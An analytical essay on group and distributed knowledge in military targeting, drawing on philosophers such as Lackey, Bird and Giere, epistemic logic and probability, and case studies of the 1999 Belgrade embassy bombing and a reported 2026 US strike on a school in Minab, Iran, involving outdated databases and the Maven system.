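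The problem is smaller for a device that can only stop attacks. Hiller and Randall note that members usually know conditional facts, such as how the vote will go if the birth rate rises. A commander who had ordered an automatic block on launches above the 5% limit, and had good reason to trust it, would know that no attack could go ahead above that limit, even if she didn't know the day's figure. For a device that starts attacks, the conditional fact is that the weapon fires if the software reports a military vehicle, and knowing this tells her very little about what it will hit.

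A group's own false beliefs may also prevent it from knowing something. Lackey supposes that most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's result, defend this belief at conferences and approve drugs because of it. The community then seems to believe the opposite too, which should defeat its claim to know the result. Povich answers that the paper might defeat the belief instead. He compares searching the literature to searching one's own memory, and argues that a reliable search would have corrected the mistake. In the depot case, the test report would then outweigh the commander's belief that the attack is within the limit, but only if consulting the report was as easy as Povich takes a literature search to be.

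### Lackey's own account

Lackey's account requires more than a simple count of the members who hold a belief. It gives a special role to a group's operative members, who are responsible for what the group believes, as a board of directors is for a company. A review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition of group belief, which requires that a significant percentage of the operative members hold the belief and that their reasons, taken together, not be substantively incoherent.

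Brown's *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* summarizes the two conditions Lackey sets for a group's belief to be justified. First, a significant proportion of the operative members must justifiably hold the belief, on grounds that are consistent when combined. Second, the total evidence that members have and should have had must sufficiently support the belief.

Lackey develops the account with puzzle cases about museum guards, most of whom justifiably believe the same thing on different grounds. In a military version, one officer might believe that a building is a military objective because it houses a headquarters, while another believes it is one because the headquarters has moved out and the army now stores ammunition there. Their reasons contradict each other, and an armed force that only counted how many officers held the belief would miss the contradiction.

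No operative member at the depot believes the error rate is 15%, so the armed force does not know this. The commander and her staff seem to believe the attack is within the limit. On the dusty day, this belief fails Lackey's second condition because the tester's figures and the operator's observation count against it, so the armed force's belief is unjustified even if every officer who holds it has been careful. On the clear day, the same two sources support the belief, but the commander has no grounds of her own for it, so the belief fails the first condition.

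This result is useful for the knowledge condition, since information elsewhere in the organization can undermine a commander's belief but cannot replace her own reasons for it. Hiller and Randall object that Lackey cannot explain how organizations such as the commission in their version of the case act sensibly on information that no member has seen. The objection is strongest where automation combines the information and weakest where nothing combines it, as at the depot.

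### Luck and skill

Virtue accounts treat knowledge as success due to ability. According to Pritchard's *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022), an individual knows something when their own cognitive skill is a significant part of why their belief is true. Someone whose brain lesion happened to cause reliably true beliefs would not have knowledge, because their skill would play no part in making those beliefs true. Skill need not be the main reason, so people can gain most of their knowledge from experts, but they must use some judgement about whom to believe.

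The last requirement provides part of the test that Horowitz and Scharre left out when they distinguished ordinary trust from blind trust. An operator who knows who tested the software, and in what conditions, uses judgement when she relies on it, unlike one who would have trusted any software the army issued.

Several philosophers have extended the idea from individuals to groups. *Evaluating distributed cognition* adapts it to the achievements of teams, and Palermos, in *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, combines distributed cognition with virtue reliabilism, the view that knowledge comes from reliable abilities. On such accounts, a team knows its result if it got the result right because of an ability that belongs to the team. The navigation team on Hutchins's ship is a good candidate, because its ability to catch errors belongs to the team. The depot organization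 showed no comparable ability on the clear day, because it would have attacked the same way in dust.

Pritchard leaves open whether any knowledge belongs irreducibly to a group, but he puts the burden of proof on those who say it does. They have to rule out two more modest descriptions. In the first, other people help someone to know, as instruments normally do. In the second, the collaboration is closer, and other people's work becomes part of one person's own thinking, so that person is the one who knows. A navigator who learns the ship's position with the help of nine other people seems to fit at least the first.

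Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, recounts an argument by K. Brad Wray that supports the same conclusion. When a scientific team is guilty of malpractice, the blame almost always falls on one researcher, which suggests that credit for knowledge also belongs to individuals. Another *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, from the same symposium, describes the risk of blaming only individuals. If an institution replaced every member of a team but kept the faulty channels of communication, the new members would be prone to the same failures. The depot organization, too, could replace all five people and attack in dust again. This is a good reason to examine the organization as a whole, but someone who does so can still hold that only people know things.

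### Giere: the team computes and people know

Ronald Giere, an American philosopher of science, combined these two positions. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he accepts Hutchins's account of the navigation team as distributed cognition. He distinguishes this from pooling, in which people only combine what each already knows. The navigation team acquires and coordinates its pieces of knowledge as it works, in a carefully organized system.

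Giere also notes that only the navigator, and perhaps his assistant, knows the ship's position until they pass it on. Hiller and Randall use the same team as an example of a crew that knows where the ship is although no member does. Giere's account fits Hutchins's description better, since whoever marks the position on the chart knows it.

Much of the later argument concerns the Hubble Space Telescope, whose pictures depend on detectors, computers, relay satellites and a large staff. Giere regards all of these together as a distributed cognitive system, but he attributes belief and knowledge only to the people in it. In another example, a person uses a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers faster than the person could alone. He thinks it would offend common sense to say that the combined system "remembers" or "forgets" the answer.

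Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argues that this position collapses into the individualism that Giere wanted to replace. He breaks the telescope's work down into four functions: capturing data (φ₁), sending them to Earth (φ₂), delivering them in a form people can read (φ₃) and turning them into knowledge (φ₄). If the overall function Φ of the system is to produce knowledge, its structure is

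(Φ_HST, φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃ → φ₄)

By Giere's own rule, only a human being can perform φ₄. But φ₄ is then the same as the overall function, just as if one part of a watch kept the time by itself. Vaesen concludes that it is at least as natural to describe two systems, an instrument that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge:

(Φ_HST, φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃) → (Φ_Scientist, φ₄)

When both descriptions explain the same things, he prefers the second because it is more conservative. He believes Hutchins meant literally that whole systems have knowledge. He does not rule this out, but he wants evidence that it explains more.

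Giere (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, replies that Vaesen relies on a "parity principle" to show that a distributed cognitive system must have cognitive states such as knowledge. Giere argues that Vaesen misinterprets this principle, which Giere himself rejects. In the version by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that Pritchard quotes, the principle is that if something outside the head does a job that would count as part of thinking if it were done inside the head, it is part of thinking. This principle is about processes, so it does not imply that the whole system knows anything.

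Vaesen's argument also depends on defining the system's task as producing knowledge. Magnus and McClamrock (2014), in *Friends with benefits!*, separate a task from the process that carries it out. They consider cognition distributed if the task would count as cognitive when one person did it and the process extends beyond that person. They take no position on whether a team has a mind. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* also denies that distributed cognition is group-level cognition by definition, because group-level cognition would require states of the group itself in addition to those of its members. If the telescope's task is to produce images, Vaesen's objection is much weaker, because he accepts that producing representations may be an achievement of the whole system.

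For weapons, this gives a workable division between an organization that finds and describes a target and a person who must know that the description is right. That requirement is demanding. In passages that Vaesen quotes, Giere says that knowledge in science requires someone to know that the results are reliably produced. By the same standard, a commander who received a correct identification on the clear day would not know it was correct unless she also had some idea of how reliable the software was in those conditions.

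### Accessible to whom, and how soon

Near the end of his 2010 article, in a passage that Hiller and Randall quote, Bird clarifies that the group's structure must enable the knowledge to play a part in what the group does, for instance in its decisions. He considers this more important than accessibility, which is only the usual means of achieving it, and he does not expect members to have direct access in every case.

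Hiller and Randall apply this to a clue in a long-buried police record. If the police consult their archive only when a particular need arises, rather than searching it systematically, the clue is not part of what the department knows. An equally old journal article can be part of what science knows, because scientists built journals and indexes so that later researchers could find such articles. A test report in a folder that no one in the chain of command would think to open is like the buried record. It might count as accessible under Bird's first remark, but it fails his considered test, because nothing in the organization brings it to bear on an attack.

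Lackey reaches nearly the same requirement from her principle about knowledge and action. The commander cannot rationally act on an error rate that neither she nor her advisers have heard of, so if an armed force knows only what it could rationally act on, it does not know the figure in the folder. Bird would accept a device that supplied the figure when the decision was made, while Lackey requires operative members who believe it, but a file that no person or machine reads meets neither condition.

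Lackey's version of Bird's definition includes the phrase "the members of S who need it". For an attack, these are the people who can still change or cancel it and anyone whose advice they will get in time. The tester can look up the 15% whenever he likes, but that does not affect the engagement. The operator may have permission to open the test report, but it would not occur to her to do so. Information is accessible to her in a useful sense only if something prompts her to look for it.

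Clark's conditions for treating an outside resource as part of a person's own memory suggest how strict a test for group knowledge might be. As Pritchard reports them, the person must normally have the resource available and habitually use it, must trust it more or less automatically, and must be able to get the information easily when needed. Clark developed them for cases like that of Otto, a man with dementia who relies on a notebook. Most archives would fail the first and third conditions. The second is a poor guide for weapons, because an operator who trusts the software as automatically as her own memory will not notice when it is wrong.

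Hiller and Randall also bring in speed. The police sometimes have to act quickly to prevent a crime, so their department must process information quickly if it is to count as knowing, while science can leave a result in a journal for decades. With invented figures, suppose it takes one minute to notice and report the dust, 30 minutes to find the test report and four minutes to combine the two and tell the commander:

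1 + 30 + 4 = 35 minutes

If its procedures start the search, the organization can find out the error rate in time for an attack due tomorrow but not for one due in ten minutes, although its people, files and procedures are the same in both cases. An armed force may therefore know enough for a planned strike on a depot but too little for an urgent strike on the same depot.

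## Pooled knowledge in logic and in probability

Logicians and computer scientists have exact terms for the difference between having the facts that imply a conclusion and knowing the conclusion. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines them for networks of computers, where each machine can act only on the information it has. The terms apply equally well to people, but they cover only what is known for certain, so reports that are only probable also require probability calculations.

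### Ruling out possible worlds

The definitions start from possible worlds, the different ways things could be. Someone indoors with the blinds down may consider both a dusty world and a clear one possible, and looking outside rules one out. In this sense, a person knows that a statement is true if they have ruled out every world in which it is false. Nobody can know something false, because the actual world always remains among the possibilities.

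If φ stands for any statement and G for a group, the four main kinds of knowledge are:

- K_i φ: person i knows φ, because φ is true in every world that i cannot tell apart from the actual one.
- E_G φ: everyone in G knows φ.
- C_G φ: φ is common knowledge in G. Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- D_G φ: φ is distributed knowledge in G. It is true in every world that is left when each member has crossed out all the worlds they can.

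Common knowledge is the strongest of the three group notions and distributed knowledge the weakest:

C_G φ → E_G φ → D_G φ → φ

Halpern and Moses illustrate the gap between E and C with a puzzle. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know whether she is muddy herself, so she can't tell whether Bob knows that somebody is. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. Alice then reasons that Bob would have said yes if he had seen a clean forehead, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons likewise. If the father had secretly told each child the same thing, neither could have worked it out. In the same way, when a commander announces a limit at a briefing, each member of her staff also learns that the others know it, which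 they wouldn't learn if she wrote to each of them separately.

### The depot in symbols

In the depot example, let p be "there is dust at the depot" and q be "the software's error rate is above the 5% limit". The operator knows p. The tester knows that p implies q, and he also knows from his figure for clear air that if p is false, q is false.

| Possible world | For the operator | For the tester | For both together |
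|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, rate above the limit (the actual world) | possible | possible | possible |
| Dust, rate within the limit | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Clear air, rate above the limit | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Clear air, rate within the limit | impossible | possible | impossible |

The operator and the tester each have two worlds left, and q is true in only one of them, so neither knows q. Together they have only the actual world left, which makes q distributed knowledge between them:

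K_operator p ∧ K_tester (p → q) → D_{operator, tester} q

The commander, the analyst and the operator do not have distributed knowledge of q without the tester, because none of them can rule out dust with a low error rate. One of the axioms in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) is that a group has all the distributed knowledge of any smaller group within it. An armed force would therefore meet a standard of distributed knowledge more easily the more people it employed, even if they never spoke to one another.

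The definition of individual knowledge is also broad. As Halpern and Moses point out, it does not require anyone to be aware of what they know or to do any reasoning. An officer who had read both the weather report and the test report would count as knowing q even if she had never connected them. Hiller and Randall deny that such a person knows q, and their view is more useful for decisions about attacks.

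### Who has to tell whom

One message is enough for someone to know q. Either the operator tells the tester about the dust, or the tester tells the operator that dust pushes the error rate above the limit, and the recipient then knows q. The tester's message is more useful because he can send it months in advance, and the operator will be watching the depot on the day. The commander starts with neither fact, so it takes at least two messages before she knows q.

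*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) calls distributed knowledge "hypothetical knowledge" because it depends on what members could learn by combining what they know. It compares 12 definitions, which differ partly in whether one member or every member must be able to learn the conclusion. Neither option suits the control of a weapon. The first is met even if only the tester can learn q, in which case the attack still goes ahead, and the second requires that the analyst be able to learn q, which the analyst does not need to know.

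Ågotnes and Wáng warn against equating distributed knowledge with what people would know after talking. Consider the statement "there is dust, and the commander does not know it". The operator knows the first half, and the commander knows the second because she is aware that she has no information about the dust. The whole statement is therefore distributed knowledge between them, but the commander can never come to know it, because telling her about the dust makes it false. Ågotnes and Wáng introduce a separate operator, R, for what is true after a group has shared everything.

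People outside an exchange may not know that it took place. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) describes a case in which Anne and Bill pool what they know and Cath doesn't find out. If the tester has warned the operator about dust without the commander's knowledge, the commander can learn nothing from the operator's silence on the day. If she knows about the warning and trusts the operator to speak up, she can take silence as a sign of clear air.

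Secrecy can also make information flow in only one direction. In an example from *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (2024), what a server and a customer come to know depends on which of them passes information to the other. If an armed force let operators report the weather to testers but kept test results from operators, only a tester would learn q, and the tester could not stop the attack.

### Two generals and a messenger

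In a classic computer science problem, two divisions of an army are on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so he waits for General B to confirm. B confirms but doesn't know whether his reply arrived, so he waits for A to acknowledge it. Each delivery adds one more level of "he knows that I know", and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

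Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose that some plan guarantees one after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that works. Whoever sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost. A smaller number would therefore have worked, which is a contradiction. This leaves only zero, and with no messages B has never heard of the plan. So under any plan that rules out a lone attack, neither general ever attacks. The same is true if the plan guarantees only that the second general will attack eventually.

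Reliable delivery does not solve the problem if the delivery time is at all uncertain. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, show that an undated message never becomes common knowledge, even if it always arrives within a nanosecond. Adding the sending time makes it common knowledge if both parties use the same clock. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition of common knowledge so that the sender has to know at the moment of sending and the receiver at the moment of receipt. Any message that is certain to arrive then becomes common knowledge, however long it takes. This does not help the generals, because their messenger can still be captured.

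For military communications, the theorem rules out guaranteed success but allows a good chance of it. Halpern and Moses expect that real generals can manage without a guarantee, and they note that a plan can make it very likely that if one general attacks, so does the other. As an example with invented figures, suppose that general A sends the order to B by three messengers on separate routes, each with a 90% chance of arriving, and attacks whether or not they arrive. The chance that B misses the order is 0.1³, or 0.1%, provided that the enemy cannot close all three routes at once.

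Lost messages are more troublesome when the order is to cancel an attack. A commander who radios "stop" to a munition and gets no reply can't tell whether the order arrived. If the munition attacks unless it receives "stop", a lost message means an unwanted strike. If it attacks only after receiving "go", a lost message means no strike, so an enemy who jams the link can prevent an attack but not cause one.

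Most engagements do not depend on simultaneous action. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves that simultaneous actions require common knowledge, whereas actions in a fixed order require only nested knowledge, such as B knowing that A knew something. An operator who may fire only after the commander has approved needs to know that she has approved, but neither of them needs an endless series of confirmations. If the commander may approve only when she knows that the error rate is within the limit, the operator can also infer that she knew this.

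### Five reports at 95%

In logic, nothing is lost by pooling. If five people each know one fact, the group has distributed knowledge of all five facts together. Real reports are only probably true, however, and the doubts accumulate. Suppose that an attack on the depot is justified only if five reports are all true: the army still uses the site, no civilians are nearby, the software has identified the vehicles correctly, the munition is working and the map coordinates are right. Suppose also that each report has a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one report makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all five are true is

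0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Each of the five people has kept their own error rate to 5%, yet more than one attack in five relies on at least one false report. Horowitz and Scharre ask each person to be adequately informed about their own part. All five can meet that standard here, even though the chance that every report behind an attack is true is well below 95%.

If an attack depends on five reports that are each 95% reliable, and their errors may be related, the probability that all five are true lies between 75% and 95%. In 100 such attacks, each report is false five times. If no two errors fall in the same attack, 25 attacks have a false report and 75 have none. If the errors always coincide, five attacks have false reports and 95 have none. A commander who wants 95% confidence that all five reports are true, however the errors are related, needs each report to be 99% reliable, since 1 − 5 × 0.01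 = 0.95.

A second person who checks each report can achieve this. If the check catches 80% of the errors, the chance that a report is still false drops from 5% to 1%, and for independent errors

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

This calculation assumes that the checker corrects every error he catches, never makes a true report false, and is no more likely to miss one error because he has missed another. If he cancels the attack instead of correcting the report, about 18% of attacks do not go ahead, and confidence in the rest is again about 95%.

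### When errors have a common source

The check catches 80% of the errors only if the checker can see what the reporter got wrong. Suppose each report draws on its own database, four-fifths of the errors come from these databases, and the checker looks up the same entries. He finds none of the database errors and 80% of the others, which is 16% of the total. Each report then has a 4.2% chance of being false after the check, so the chance that all five are true is 0.958⁵, or about 0.81. The check raises confidence by three percentage points, whereas an independent check would raise it by 18.

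Suppose instead that all five reports rely on a single database and are false whenever it is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. The probability that all five are true is then 95%, higher than if their errors were independent, because the errors all occur in the same few attacks. But checking the reports against that database cannot raise that probability, and their consistency with one another is no evidence that the database is right.

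A common source does most harm when several reports answer the same question. Five independent sensors that each misidentify a lorry 5% of the time will all misidentify it about once in 3.2 million cases (0.05⁵). If one fault causes all their errors, they will all be wrong in one case in 20. The ship's three bearings shared an error in this way when the compass was off. People in the organization may not notice the common source, because the analyst and the checker each know which database they used but may not know that they used the same one.

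### What has to be known before acting

Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle is that if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know when acting that the condition holds. His example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine loses contact with the bank, it has to refuse even a rich customer. If it paid her without knowing her balance, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it could not tell the two cases apart.

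The commander at the depot cannot tell the dusty day from the clear one, so if she orders the attack on the clear day, she will also order it on the dusty day and exceed her own limit. A rule that mentions only the error rate therefore also requires her to know that the rate is acceptable, unless another person or a system with that information can block the launch. Distributed knowledge is too weak for this, since on both days the operator and the tester could work out together whether the rate is acceptable, but the attack still goes ahead. Control does not require common knowledge, because the commander can act correctly without everyone else knowing that she knows the rate.

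Moses's principle applies to conditions that must never fail, but no commander can be certain of her five reports. If her rule tolerates some risk, she needs enough confidence that all five are correct, so someone has to combine the figures and ask about common sources before she decides. The principle also uses a weak sense of "knowing". Moses applies it to a jellyfish that must not sting itself, so an automatic block with a dust sensor could satisfy it without anyone understanding why dust matters.

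## From intelligence analysts to the target list

The analyst in the depot example had month-old information. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, some of the records used for its opening strikes were more than ten years old, and one described a primary school as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the observation never reached the people who ordered the strike.

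### From an image to a strike order

An analyst's observation usually starts with a satellite image. The analyst compares it with earlier images and notes anything new, such as a wall or a row of lorries. Planners can rely on seeing the note only if someone also enters it in the official target database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains for the US armed forces. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, each potential target in the database has a "basic encyclopedia" entry.

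Specialists designate a building as a target years before any attack, under several layers of oversight. Its database entry might then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike, according to an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The planners then generate lists from the database and can rank the targets, for instance by distance or the probability of destroying them.

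The combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region, assembles the final list. Its commander may then order target vetting, a review of the accuracy of the intelligence behind each proposed target, in which officials look at new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. Vetting is an "optional process", according to Bloomberg reporters who saw the current US targeting doctrine (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times). Lawyers also consider whether the attack would be lawful, the commander approves it, and a launch crew receives the coordinates.

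After a target is entered in the database, most people who handle it work from the description and never study the place. A lawyer may correctly conclude that the law permits an attack on a naval headquarters, and a ship's crew may hit the given coordinates exactly, even though the building there is not a naval headquarters. Vetting is the step for checking the record against the place.

### Knowing who knows

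Nobody can read everything an intelligence service writes down, so its members need to know where to look. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory in the 1980s for a group's shared sense of which member or record holds which information. He started with couples. If one partner remembers when the car needs a service and the other remembers the relatives' birthdays, each can answer questions about both by asking the other. In *Transactive Memory* (1987), Wegner distinguishes information from its label (what it is about) and its location (who or what holds it). A person who knows only the label and the location can still get the information.

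Wegner later described three processes that keep such a memory working. Members update their picture of who knows what, pass new information to whoever is supposed to hold it, and ask the right person when they need information.

Two experiments suggest that this shared picture has effects separate from what each person has learned. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond gave memory tasks to dating couples and to pairs of strangers. The couples remembered more than the strangers when they could divide the material as they liked, but less when the experimenters decided who should remember which topics, apparently because the imposed division clashed with their own. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble radios and tested them a week later in groups of three.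 Groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately.

These groups were tiny, and their members had met. Couples can tell who knows what because they know each other, but a large intelligence service has to rely on databases and their indexes. Suppose that one of 1,000 analysts has a fact that a planner needs. If the planner knows that one of them has it but not which one, she will have to ask about 500 people on average. If she doesn't know that the fact exists, she has no reason to ask anyone. In Hiller and Randall's example of the society that memorized pi, the sheet of names was this kind of index, so burning it destroyed the society's knowledge.

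### The embassy that had moved

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, explained the attack to the Chinese government in June, and CIA director George Tenet explained it to a congressional committee in July.

By their account, the CIA had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in the same part of the city. Its officers had the street address but no map that marked the building, so they estimated its position from the house numbers on nearby streets. That method can locate a neighbourhood but is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb, and the coordinates they arrived at were those of the embassy.

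A check against the databases should have exposed the mistake. The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but the military and intelligence databases still had it at its old address across the river. US officials had visited the new building several times, but nobody had entered its location in the databases that targeting staff used, so the reviewers found no embassy at the coordinates. In Wegner's terms, the visitors had the information but did not pass it to the record meant to hold it.

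One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency's headquarters. He raised his doubts more than once with colleagues and with staff at the military task force that ran the strikes, but his doubts never reached anyone senior enough to cancel the attack. He did not know that the building was an embassy. Officials who had been there could have told him, but he did not know to ask them.

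This is the explanation of the government that dropped the bombs, and the Chinese government rejected it.

### A school in a naval compound

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the compound.

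Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose findings feature in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A later Bloomberg account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

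Commercial satellite images recorded the building's change of use. According to Straight Arrow News's summary of the imagery, the school building and the base formed one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The site operated openly as a school, and by 2018 it had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

Most of what the public knows about how the building stayed on the target list comes from unnamed officials and other anonymous sources. According to Bloomberg's sources, an intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official target database, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported, according to the Los Angeles Times, that an analyst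 noticed that the building appeared to be a school and told one other person.

These may be two versions of the same event, but they differ about what was known. A remark that a wall has gone up should lead a careful reader to look again, but identifying the building as a school should take it off the target list.

Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database. The missing link between the two systems does not fully explain this, because the painted walls were visible in recent images. The reviewers may have used old pictures, since, according to the Times, targeting officials were working with imagery seven years out of date. They may also have missed the changes, or noticed them and assumed that someone else would correct the record. Each review could have made the entry look more trustworthy, because a planner would reasonably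 trust a record more if colleagues had examined it several times.

### Two databases

The official record was in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. A more automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, is years behind schedule. Both are now in use, but the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

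MIDB is the basis for both the target lists and the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. If it wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, the school can appear on a target list and be missing from the no-strike list, and comparing the two won't reveal the error. The no-strike check in Belgrade was useless for much the same reason.

At least two systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to the authoritative database, the MIDB. An analyst who writes in one of them has recorded the information, as a member of a transactive memory should, but in a place where planners don't look. A planner who reads only the MIDB entry has no sign that the remark exists, although anyone who knew about it could find it easily.

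The organization already had experience of how old its targeting records could be and how long they took to correct. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, they updated several thousand outdated North Korean targets, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

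### What staff expected of Maven

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first blow had shortened the time for finalizing targets. A calculation with invented figures shows how little a short delay would have bought. If 1,000 records each need four hours of checking, and 50 analysts work ten hours a day, the job takes

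1,000 × 4 ÷ (50 × 10) = 8 days

Staff who can't check everything have to choose what to check first. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's finding that analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but it protects civilians poorly because the people inside a building can change.

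The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and commanding operations. Planners can use it to generate target lists, partly with AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude. Preparing such lists once took staff hours, but before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

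Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials who told the Los Angeles Times about this expectation could not explain why staff held it. Palantir's spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence ..." and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contracts specify.

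Wegner's theory describes this mistake well. Staff were wrong about who or what was checking for old data, just as two partners at home can each wrongly think the other has locked the door. A wrong belief about this is more dangerous than none, since someone who doesn't know who checks the records may check them herself. Speed makes the problem worse, because an officer who receives a finished list after a few minutes sees only the result and loses the chance to notice an odd entry during hours of assembling it.

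Early reports played down the role of technology. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human failing. Newser, summarizing the news site Semafor, reported that former officials blamed human mistakes throughout the targeting chain. The later accounts of over-reliance on AI are compatible with this, because software can work as its maker intended while people trust it to do something else.

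### Warnings that commanders overrode

In July 2026 CNN cited sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes CNN's report as saying that the information "needed to be re-vetted". Three sources described the warnings. Two of them said that commanders had set the warnings aside for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists, and that this had contributed directly to the school strike.

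CNN's report is consistent with Bloomberg's because they concern different facts. The analyst's remark was about what had happened at this site, and it got lost. The alerts were about the age of the records, and they reached the people in charge, who disregarded them. An old record may still be correct, and the record of a naval base that has been there for decades often is. A commander who overrides an age warning is betting that the record is still correct.

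The bet looks much better for one target than for a long list. Suppose that 1,000 targets depend on old records and that one record in 500 now describes a civilian building as a military one. For any single target the risk is 0.2%. For the whole list, the expected number of civilian buildings is

1,000 × 0.002 = 2

and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An officer who judges each strike on its own can honestly consider every one of them safe enough and still approve a list that almost certainly contains a terrible mistake.

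Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would help keep knowledge from being lost, but it might not keep people from disregarding it. If the 2019 remark had appeared as one more alert, commanders in a hurry might have bypassed it. If the remark had instead led someone to change the building's entry from "naval facility" to "school", a planner's search for naval facilities would not have returned the building, even if the planner ignored alerts.

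It is unclear how much commanders could have learned from the alerts about Minab in particular. If most Iranian records carried the same alert, it could not help anyone pick out the few that were wrong. It did show that the whole list needed checking. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but the Minab site stayed on the list after whatever vetting it received.

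### What the investigations have found

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the attack that the United States was responsible. According to preliminary findings in March, which sources described to CNN, Centcom had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

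The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which establish among other things whether the strike hit the intended target, took less than a week. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official said the independent investigation, which the Centcom commander had assigned to an Air Force general from outside the command, was meant to replace it. Centcom received the general's findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need for further inquiry, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

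CNN's sources also said that Centcom had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so that only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders were still launching strikes against Iran at the time and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. If the sources are right, this restriction was deliberate, whereas the 2019 remark failed to reach commanders because two systems were not connected. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites one source who said the third stage was missing because the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a DIA assessment undermined the president's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

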